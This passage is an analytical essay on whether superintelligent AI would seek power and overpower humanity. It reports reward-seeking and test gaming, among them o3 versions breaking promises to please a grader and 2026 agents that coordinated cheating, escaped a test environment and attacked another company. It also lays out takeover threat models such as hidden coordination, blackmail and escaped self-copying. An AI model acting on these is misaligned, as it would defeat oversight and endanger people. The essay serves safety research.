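A system that tries to become more coherent may fail. In one of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such repairs work more often than they fail, but nobody has measured how fast real systems become more coherent, or how coherent a system has to be before it is dangerous.

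A robot that acts on prewritten reflexes is a better model of some human-level systems than of a superintelligence. Nobody could write reflexes in advance for a problem that would occupy a whole scientific field for years, so a superintelligence would have to find new ways to reach its objective and recover when they failed. This means it must be highly goal-directed within a single task. It is less clear that the same goal would govern all its tasks, since a mathematician can pursue a proof relentlessly and have no overall plan for life.

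### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The largest experimental study of the question is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from an earlier essay by one of the authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The study gives an AI system the same task many times and divides its error into two parts:

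$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the system's average response is from the right one. Variance is how much individual responses scatter around that average. The system's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. A system with an error-incoherence of 0 makes the same mistakes every time, as a system with a wrong goal might, while the mistakes of a system at 1 have no consistent direction.

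For example, suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct, and a system picks A in four tries out of ten and each of the others in two. If the correct answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0), the system's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is the squared distance between the two, which is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from the average answer, which is 0.72. The total error is the sum of the two, 1.20, and variance makes up 60% of it. The table compares this system with three others.

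| Answers in ten tries | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

This version of the split uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of predictions. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on information theory, and found similar patterns with both.

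The system in the last row of the table scores as the most incoherent of the four, even though its only wrong answer is B. If a system makes the same mistake every time it errs, its error-incoherence on this measure equals the share of tries it gets right. A system that sabotaged its work in the same way once in a hundred tries, at random, would therefore score 99%, while one that sabotaged every attempt at a particular task would score 0% on that task.

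### What longer reasoning and larger models did

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks were answering science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing real software faults as an agent (SWE-bench), and answering questions about topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each system answered each question about 30 times.

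For every model and kind of task, the longer a system reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Part of the reason may be that hard questions take longer, so the researchers also took attempts at the same question and compared those with more reasoning than the median to those with less. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

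Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks came closer to the target, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

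When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often gets only one attempt, because it can't take back an email or a payment.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary for a general audience imagines an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. Such an accident would still harm people nearby. But an AI that fails this way does not hide what it did or try again after somebody stops it, and the disempowerment premise usually relies on a system that does both.

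### How far the results extend

The sharpest published criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong user RobertM. He points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a system can score high while making hardly any errors. For example, if a system has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all of its error is incoherent. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a system wouldn't pursue goals that conflict with his interests. He also thinks the small networks' mistakes are failures of ability and tell us little about what a superintelligence would be inclined to do.

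Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hasty first version of the public summary, but defended the paper. He would much rather face a system whose unintended goals differ from one run to the next, since its copies would then be less likely to pursue the same bad goal. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments. Trends in overall error have held from toy systems to very capable ones, and he thinks trends in the components of that error may hold too.

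That is a reasonable hope for the result on reasoning length, which appeared everywhere it was tested, but a weaker basis for claims about model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replies that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But one of those two is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which 15 people listed and ranked animals, institutions, AI models and famous humans. Only the third setting tested language models of different sizes, and its results were mixed. The paper's revised summary now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

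Even the result on reasoning length has another possible explanation. As *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out, a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long chain can justify any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions, not the models. A different post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, predicts that most of the incoherence comes from systems losing track of instructions they read thousands of words earlier. Repeating the instructions just before the system acts would test this. If the prediction is right, better memory would remove much of the incoherence, and a superintelligence would presumably have better memory.

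Developers are also trying to remove this inconsistency, at least indirectly. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly since 2023, and a system that drifts from its goal cannot finish a long task. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that smarter systems will act more like optimisers of what their training rewards. His claim is about the errors that remain, which developers do not try to make more or less consistent.

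Hägele and colleagues give a reason why those errors might change in kind near superintelligence. They divide bias into the system's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. As ability grows, variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink towards zero. A mistake in the objective would not shrink, because the system is doing what its training rewarded, and they worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate. Their experiments could hardly have detected it, because the tasks had clear correct answers. A human-level system's errors might therefore be mostly inconsistent, while its superintelligent successor might consistently pursue the wrong goal.

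Part of the dispute is about the word "coherence". One commenter on RobertM's post distinguished a relative sense, how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from an absolute sense, how much it can coordinate at all. In the relative sense, Google was probably more coherent when it had ten employees, and a worm may be more coherent than a person. But a young civilisation of orcas would be safer next to the worm than next to the person. The commenter also doubted that a growing mind must have one grand project that all its smaller projects serve. They thought AI could be extremely dangerous anyway, because a loosely organised superintelligence with great enough abilities could still get its way on most of the things it has opinions about.

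### Evidence that consistency grows

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is closer to the subject of the coherence argument. It tests whether one utility function could account for language models' choices across many scenarios. It found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that models develop value systems that nobody programmed.

This is compatible with the Hot Mess results, since a person can have settled views about what matters and still make erratic mistakes in a long calculation. The main weakness of *Utility Engineering* as evidence of goal-directedness is that it studies stated preferences. A model that learned from human writing may rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

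Work on *reward-seeking* is more directly about how systems act. A reward-seeking system works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) will reward, and acts accordingly. This is hard to detect because a system that follows its developers' intentions behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model cares about the grader's opinion by changing what the model believes. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by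 breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cares about the grader's opinion, the two copies should behave differently.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
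| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 evaluations of coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. The change was small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the model did not simply become more obedient to everyone. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

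The later o3 shows why it is hard to judge consistency from the outside. It broke its promise nearly every time in one condition and kept it nearly every time in the other. That would look erratic to anyone who thought its goal was to be honest or to finish tasks, but it is quite consistent as a pursuit of the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and say it can vary with the setting, so a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

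The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This might be because Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, or because the two models were built differently in other ways.

In theory, reward-seeking should become more common as training covers more kinds of task. If 1,000 training episodes come from ten kinds of task, the system practises each kind 100 times and can learn habits that suit it. If every episode is a different kind of task, the system practises each task-specific habit only once, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a simple mathematical model, where sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking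 dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Teun van der Weij and his co-authors later developed a more general framework, the "trait selection decomposition", in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

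Doing what the user really wants also works across environments, so variety alone does not favour the bad trait over the good one. The bad trait gains its advantage on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, because a system that follows the grader scores higher on them than one that does what the user wants, and training strengthens whatever made it do so. Better graders would reduce this advantage. But making a superintelligence would mean grading work that people can't easily check, so mistakes could become more common just as the training becomes broader.

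Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluation. For example, systems write the expected test results directly into their code or play down problems in their work. Getting a good score on the present task is a more limited goal than the classical argument assumes, and it gives a system no obvious reason to acquire vast resources. But Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing constrains such a system's behaviour when no grader is present, and that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the grading.

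### A superintelligence that only answers questions

All this assumes that a superintelligence would act in the world. Many of the tasks people want it to do, such as explaining a disease or checking a proof, seem to need only answers. Bostrom's 2014 book discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a system of this kind in detail.

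The proposed "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that builds theories to explain the available data and one that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to please anyone or achieve anything in it. Besides helping scientists, it could supervise other systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Such a system would lack the agentic planning that Carlsmith's argument requires, however intelligent it became.

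It might be difficult to keep such a system free of goals. Answering a hard scientific question already requires some planning, because the system has to decide which calculations to run and which experiments to request. If developers reward it for predictions that come true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Anyone with access could also easily turn it into one that pursues goals, by repeatedly asking which action would most increase a company's profits and connecting the answers to a program that carries them out.

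People would have strong reasons to let more capable systems act without approval. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that leave every decision to a person, partly because the person is slow. This pressure increases as systems become more capable. If a person needs ten minutes to approve each piece of work, approval takes up about 2% of the total time when the system spends eight hours on each piece, and 91% when it spends one minute. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

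Grace also sees incentives in the other direction. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal very hard is a bad product. She expects the market to settle on a moderate degree of agency, but one still higher than would be best for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Her essay also imagined a future in which most customers want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That future looks less likely now, because developers have since put much effort into agents that write software and use computers.

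Market pressure for moderation might not persist as agents approach superintelligence. It depends on customers noticing when an agent goes too far, and on the agent being weak enough that people can survive its early mistakes. A laboratory that builds only a question-answering system also does nothing to stop a competitor from building an agent. Bengio's proposal to use such a system as a guard partly addresses this problem, but the guard would have to predict the effects of plans made by agents that may be as intelligent as it is, and the competitor would have to agree to install it.

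## Whether more capable systems have more reason to seek power

A system can pursue a goal consistently without threatening anyone. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. The case for catastrophe assumes that most goals are different, and that almost anyone who wants something badly enough would find more power useful for getting it.

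Omohundro's 2008 version of the instrumental convergence thesis describes "basic AI drives", tendencies that a system will have unless someone specifically counteracts them. They include protecting itself, keeping its goals, improving itself and acquiring resources. Bostrom's 2012 version adds better technology to the list and is explicitly about likelihood. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things because they would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, as Bales and colleagues point out, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

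### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis runs two claims together, and that the risk argument needs a third:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

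Goal realization is the easiest to defend, and it is trivial if "power" means the ability to get what one wants at no cost. But Gallow notes that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent AI will collect them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It is not obvious, for instance, that raising a goal's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million promotes it.

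Goal pursuit is harder to establish because it depends on what the agent would have to give up and what else it could do. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to make that much, since the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Agents also have several goals. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

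Critics also dispute some items on the list. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues mention, thinks an AI might avoid improving itself if it could not control its successor's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Catastrophic goal pursuit is a much stronger claim still, because it concerns how far an agent would go to get power. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Misalignment alone is not enough reason to expect an AI to seek such control. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad thinks an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care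 so much about something else that disempowerment hardly mattered in comparison. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and that always acts optimally for whatever rewards it has.

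A small case shows how the result works. Suppose an agent has two choices. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it running and lets it pick any of $n$ end states, where it will then stay. Every final state, including shutdown, gets its reward independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so it heads for the final state with the highest reward. There are $n+1$ of these, and each is equally likely to be the best, so

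$$P(\text{agent avoids shutdown}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If an agent could end up shut down or in one of several other end states, and each is equally likely to be the best for its goal, the chance that it does better by avoiding shutdown is 75% with three other end states and 99% with ninety-nine. The agent does not have to fear death or enjoy power for this to hold, because shutdown is one option among many and any single option is unlikely to be the best.

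Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state onward, across the different reward functions it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two end states gets 0.67, and one that can choose among three gets 0.75, so avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power in this sense.

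The theorem does not require independent rewards. It starts with any assignment of rewards and counts how many ways of shuffling them among the states favour each set of options. If shutdown is one of four final states, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to shuffle them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and the other 18 favour staying on. In more complicated environments, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour survival, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

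This result seems to get stronger as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can reach more final states. An appendix to the paper describes an environment with five final states, two of which are nearly impossible to find. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets an average reward. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it gets the highest of their three rewards, and if it learns to reach all five, it gets the highest of five. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's expected reward, and so its power, rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.83 as it learns.

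However, the formula gives little reason to treat superintelligence as a special case. Going from 3 end states to 99 makes the agent 24 percentage points more likely to avoid shutdown, while going from 99 to a million adds only one point. A human-level system can already do a great many things if people leave it running. If the theorem described real systems well, nearly all of them would have a reason to resist shutdown by the time they reached human level, and superintelligence would mainly make them better at resisting.

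Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their agents act optimally and can see the whole state of their environment, whereas trained systems rarely act optimally and most real tasks hide some information. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Why counting options may mislead

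Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The simplest is that resistance to shutdown is no evidence that an AI would try to disempower humanity, though it would matter a great deal if the AI were already trying, since people could not then simply turn it off. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to achieve goals, and it would be equally useful to an AI that wanted to save the whales.

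Another objection is that there seems to be an absurdly easy fix. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In one it counts sheep, and in the others it does something equally harmless. If Dreamland has 100 states, and every state again gets its reward independently, the small case changes completely:

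| End states outside | Chance of avoiding a single shutdown state | Chance of avoiding Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 3% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 91% |

Developers could lower the last figure by making Dreamland bigger. A defender of the theorem could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but points out that it gives up on predicting behaviour by counting states.

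The second answer seems right. An agent that wants to build or prove things will care about differences between the states outside Dreamland, but not about which sheep it counts there. Shutdown and Dreamland are then equally bad for it, so it has reason to avoid both. But this assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such assumption.

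The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were rearranged among its options. Thorstad might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to rearrange the values that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to become one.

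Training similarly makes some values much more likely than others. Suppose, for illustration, that training has a 95% chance of making a system prefer shutdown whenever people ask for it, and otherwise leaves its values random. Its chance of resisting is then

$$0.05 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which stays below 5% however many options the system has. In this example, the reliability of training matters far more than the number of options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that rewards which do not encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to find.

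### What random desires imply

Gallow grants the pessimists' assumption that an AI might have any desires, and asks what would follow. The AI, called Sia, is superintelligent and perfectly rational, and its desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. How much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much it values another.

In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone. The possible worlds in the model include Sia's own choices, so an AI that values calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating to use humanity's atoms for something else.

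When there are three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be Sia's favourite. One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has a single certain outcome, Sia values it exactly as much as that outcome, which could be very high or very low. If an act could have many different outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so it is rarely the best option available. Under one further assumption, that Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the relevant quantity for an act $A$ is

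$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. It equals 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, and a 33% and a 29% chance of choosing the other two.

This bias against leaving things to chance does not obviously favour the means on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement could leave more to chance, because Sia may be unable to predict what a cleverer version of itself would do. Staying alive could also leave more to chance if Sia is a disruptive presence in the world.

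Gallow also finds biases towards preserving desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second bias fits the shutdown example, where staying on is attractive because it lets the agent pick its favourite end state. If chance picked the end state instead, the agent would be as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on. But having more choices differs from having more resources, and taking over the world does not necessarily bring more choices. Thorstad notes that disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

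These results are only partly reassuring. Bales and colleagues point out that the results depend on the assumption that desires are random, while trained systems are unlikely to have random goals. An AI that developers have trained for years to make money, for example, is unlikely to be indifferent to money. We also cannot infer from the results whether power-seeking increases with ability, because Sia is perfectly rational from the start.

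### If taking control were easy

One reply to these doubts applies specifically to superintelligence. Most people don't try to become billionaires, since it is hard work and they would probably fail. A superintelligence might find it easy to gain power, so a much weaker motive could be enough to make it try.

Gallow answers one version of this reply. He argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that costs would be low for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires. This is a good answer about costs such as breaking a promise, which an AI may or may not mind. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, because if an agent wants what a plan would bring, a 99% chance of success makes the plan more attractive than a 10% chance does.

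Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, examines the reply in more detail. He had come to regard the treatment of instrumental convergence as one of the weakest parts of his earlier six-premise report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In the newer essay, he says that an AI's decision whether to seek power depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She has to consider whether she wants the money enough to spend her life on the run, whether she minds stealing, what would happen if the police caught her, and how much she likes her job.

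A simple formula can express this. Let $S$ be the value to the AI of taking control successfully, after subtracting anything it dislikes about the methods. Let $F$ be the value of trying and failing, $B$ the value of its best alternative, and $p$ the chance of success. Trying is worthwhile for the AI if

$$p\,(S-B) > (1-p)\,(B-F)$$

The left side is what the system could gain and the right side is what it could lose, each weighted by its probability. The table shows how large the gain from success must be for the left side to be greater.

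| Chance of success | Smallest worthwhile gain, compared with the loss from failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times as large |
| 50% | equally large |
| 90% | 11% as large |
| 99% | 1% as large |
| 99.9% | 0.1% as large |

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments assume a superintelligence at the bottom of this table, which could take over the world very easily in many ways. Such a system would barely have to consider failure. Its scruples would matter less, since it could look for a way to take over that did not violate them. For example, a rule against killing might not stop it from designing another AI that kills. A slight preference for being in control would then be enough to make it take over. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example, from Bostrom's 2014 book, of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so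 that it can keep checking that it really has.

Greater ability might also make short-term goals less safe. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing by breaking into other computers if it can't break in and use them in that time, but a much faster AI might be able to do both.

A superintelligence would be more likely to succeed if it tried to gain power, which is probably the best reason to expect more power-seeking from it than from human-level AI. A human-level system that expects to fail nine times out of ten needs a very strong motive to try. But if it expects its developers to delete it or change its goals anyway, it has little to lose by failing and might try even at poor odds.

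But better odds can only reduce the necessary gain towards zero. If an AI prefers the alternative to control, $S$ is less than $B$ and the left side of the formula is negative, so better odds cannot make it want control. Thorstad thinks most people have this preference. They would expect to fail if they tried to dominate the world, but they also find the prospect unappealing.

In a different example, quoted in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says that most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. So people do take power when it is easy. However, picking up the cheque harms nobody, while the bank robbery that Thorstad refuses to commit would be wrong even if it were equally easy. Laziness, fear and concern for others all seem to make people reluctant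 to seek power, and easy success would remove only the first two.

An AI might care less about people than humans do. One that slightly overvalues green tea, but otherwise cares about people as we would want, has no reason to take over, however easy it is. But if an AI is indifferent to people, even a weak ambition is enough reason to take over when doing so is easy. If a single superintelligence without concern for people could take control, it is not enough for most systems to have that concern. We also do not really know how many people would turn down a safe and effortless way to rule the world, because nobody has ever had one.

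Even a selfish AI might prefer peace to a takeover. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that even if a takeover were easy, an AI could instead get very rich through trade and compromise, and it would not take over if doing so left it even slightly worse off. Another commenter expected AI systems to see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. Which of them is right probably depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that could get everything it wants by trading would gain little by seizing the rest, but one that always wants more would have less reason to share.

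### What language models' moral understanding can tell us

Thorstad also has a more direct reason to doubt that AI would go to such lengths: current language models understand morality quite well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, the system gives every living person tumours within weeks so that it can test millions of drugs. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

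Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about a simpler failure, in which researchers trained a small AI system to open chests with keys. The system came to value the keys themselves, so it collected them and ignored the chests. GPT-4o explained why this would be a mistake. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

This evidence probably extends to superintelligence for failures of understanding, since a superintelligence would presumably understand a request to cure cancer at least as well as GPT-4o did. More capable systems therefore seem less likely to cause a catastrophe by taking an instruction too literally, at least if developers can give them goals in ordinary language. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and the evidence about whether systems will care is much weaker.

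What an AI says about its intentions becomes weaker evidence as it becomes more capable. Thorstad acknowledges that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. GPT-4o probably couldn't have hidden such a plan for long, so its answer is some evidence of how it was inclined to behave. But a superintelligence would give the same answer whether it was kind or hostile.

Systems also sometimes behave worse than their statements suggest. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported on a test in which OpenAI had unintentionally given its agents tasks they could not complete legitimately. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of the test environment, and some attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that many of the agents'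 actions were not part of any specific plan to cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group.

This is fairly good evidence that systems well short of superintelligence pursue goals, since the agents sought general-purpose resources without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would pursue goals in catastrophic ways. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no easy way to take control of the world, so their behaviour cannot show whether they would have used one.

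## Whether greater intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity

An AI that tried to take control might fail, because people would at first have the armies, the off switches and nearly all the property. AI systems might overcome these advantages by sheer numbers, even if none was cleverer than a person. A single superintelligence might instead overcome them with better plans and technology.

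### Winning by numbers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky leaves motives aside and supposes that AI systems of roughly human ability are working together to overthrow humanity. Each can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He thinks they could win, mainly because training such a system costs far more than running it. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes about $10^{30}$ computing operations and that one running copy needs about $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

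$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

The number is this large because Karnofsky assumes a training run with some 50,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's, which took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. If human-level AI took only $10^{28}$ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 3 million copies. Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers falls between the two.

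MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how fast an AI population could grow. Under the trends in the Forethought paper, the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year. In the paper's slower scenarios, AI research effort grows about 12-fold or 5-fold a year. The table applies all three rates to a hypothetical million copies and shows when they would outnumber the world's 5 billion working-age people.

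| Growth per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 25 million | 625 million | 15.6 billion | 2.6 years |
| 12-fold | 12 million | 144 million | 1.7 billion | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | 5 million | 25 million | 125 million | 5.3 years |

New hardware accounts for little of the growth in the top row. By itself, it would turn a million copies into about 6 million in two years. The remaining hundredfold increase comes from lower running costs per copy. The evidence for it is largely that prices have fallen, but competition between sellers also lowers prices. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model to about a third each year. At that rate, and with the same hardware growth, a million copies become 56 million in two years instead of 625 million.

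The calculation also assumes that developers use all the gains to run more copies of the same system. They could instead run fewer copies of a better one, or use the computers for training. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the 25-fold growth with growth of about 4% a year in the number of human researchers, but those researchers also get better tools every year, including AI.

A bigger omission is that the number of copies doesn't measure what they control. Suppose 625 million copies are answering emails and writing software for different customers. To act together against humanity, they would need compatible goals, a way to communicate that people did not notice or could not stop, and some protection from being switched off. The agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating in 2026 show that current systems can do some of this on a small scale. Hiding a plan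 among hundreds of millions of copies would be harder. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, about 300 of them would. But exact copies might not behave independently, so perhaps nearly all of them would keep the secret.

Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that people could switch the AI systems off, so he thinks the systems would need at least one "headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might pay or blackmail people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. If AI systems already operated many military drones, they might simply defend some territory. He thinks restricting human-level AI to a few computers would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could earn money, rent servers and copy itself. He expects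 some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly once rebels see a chance of winning.

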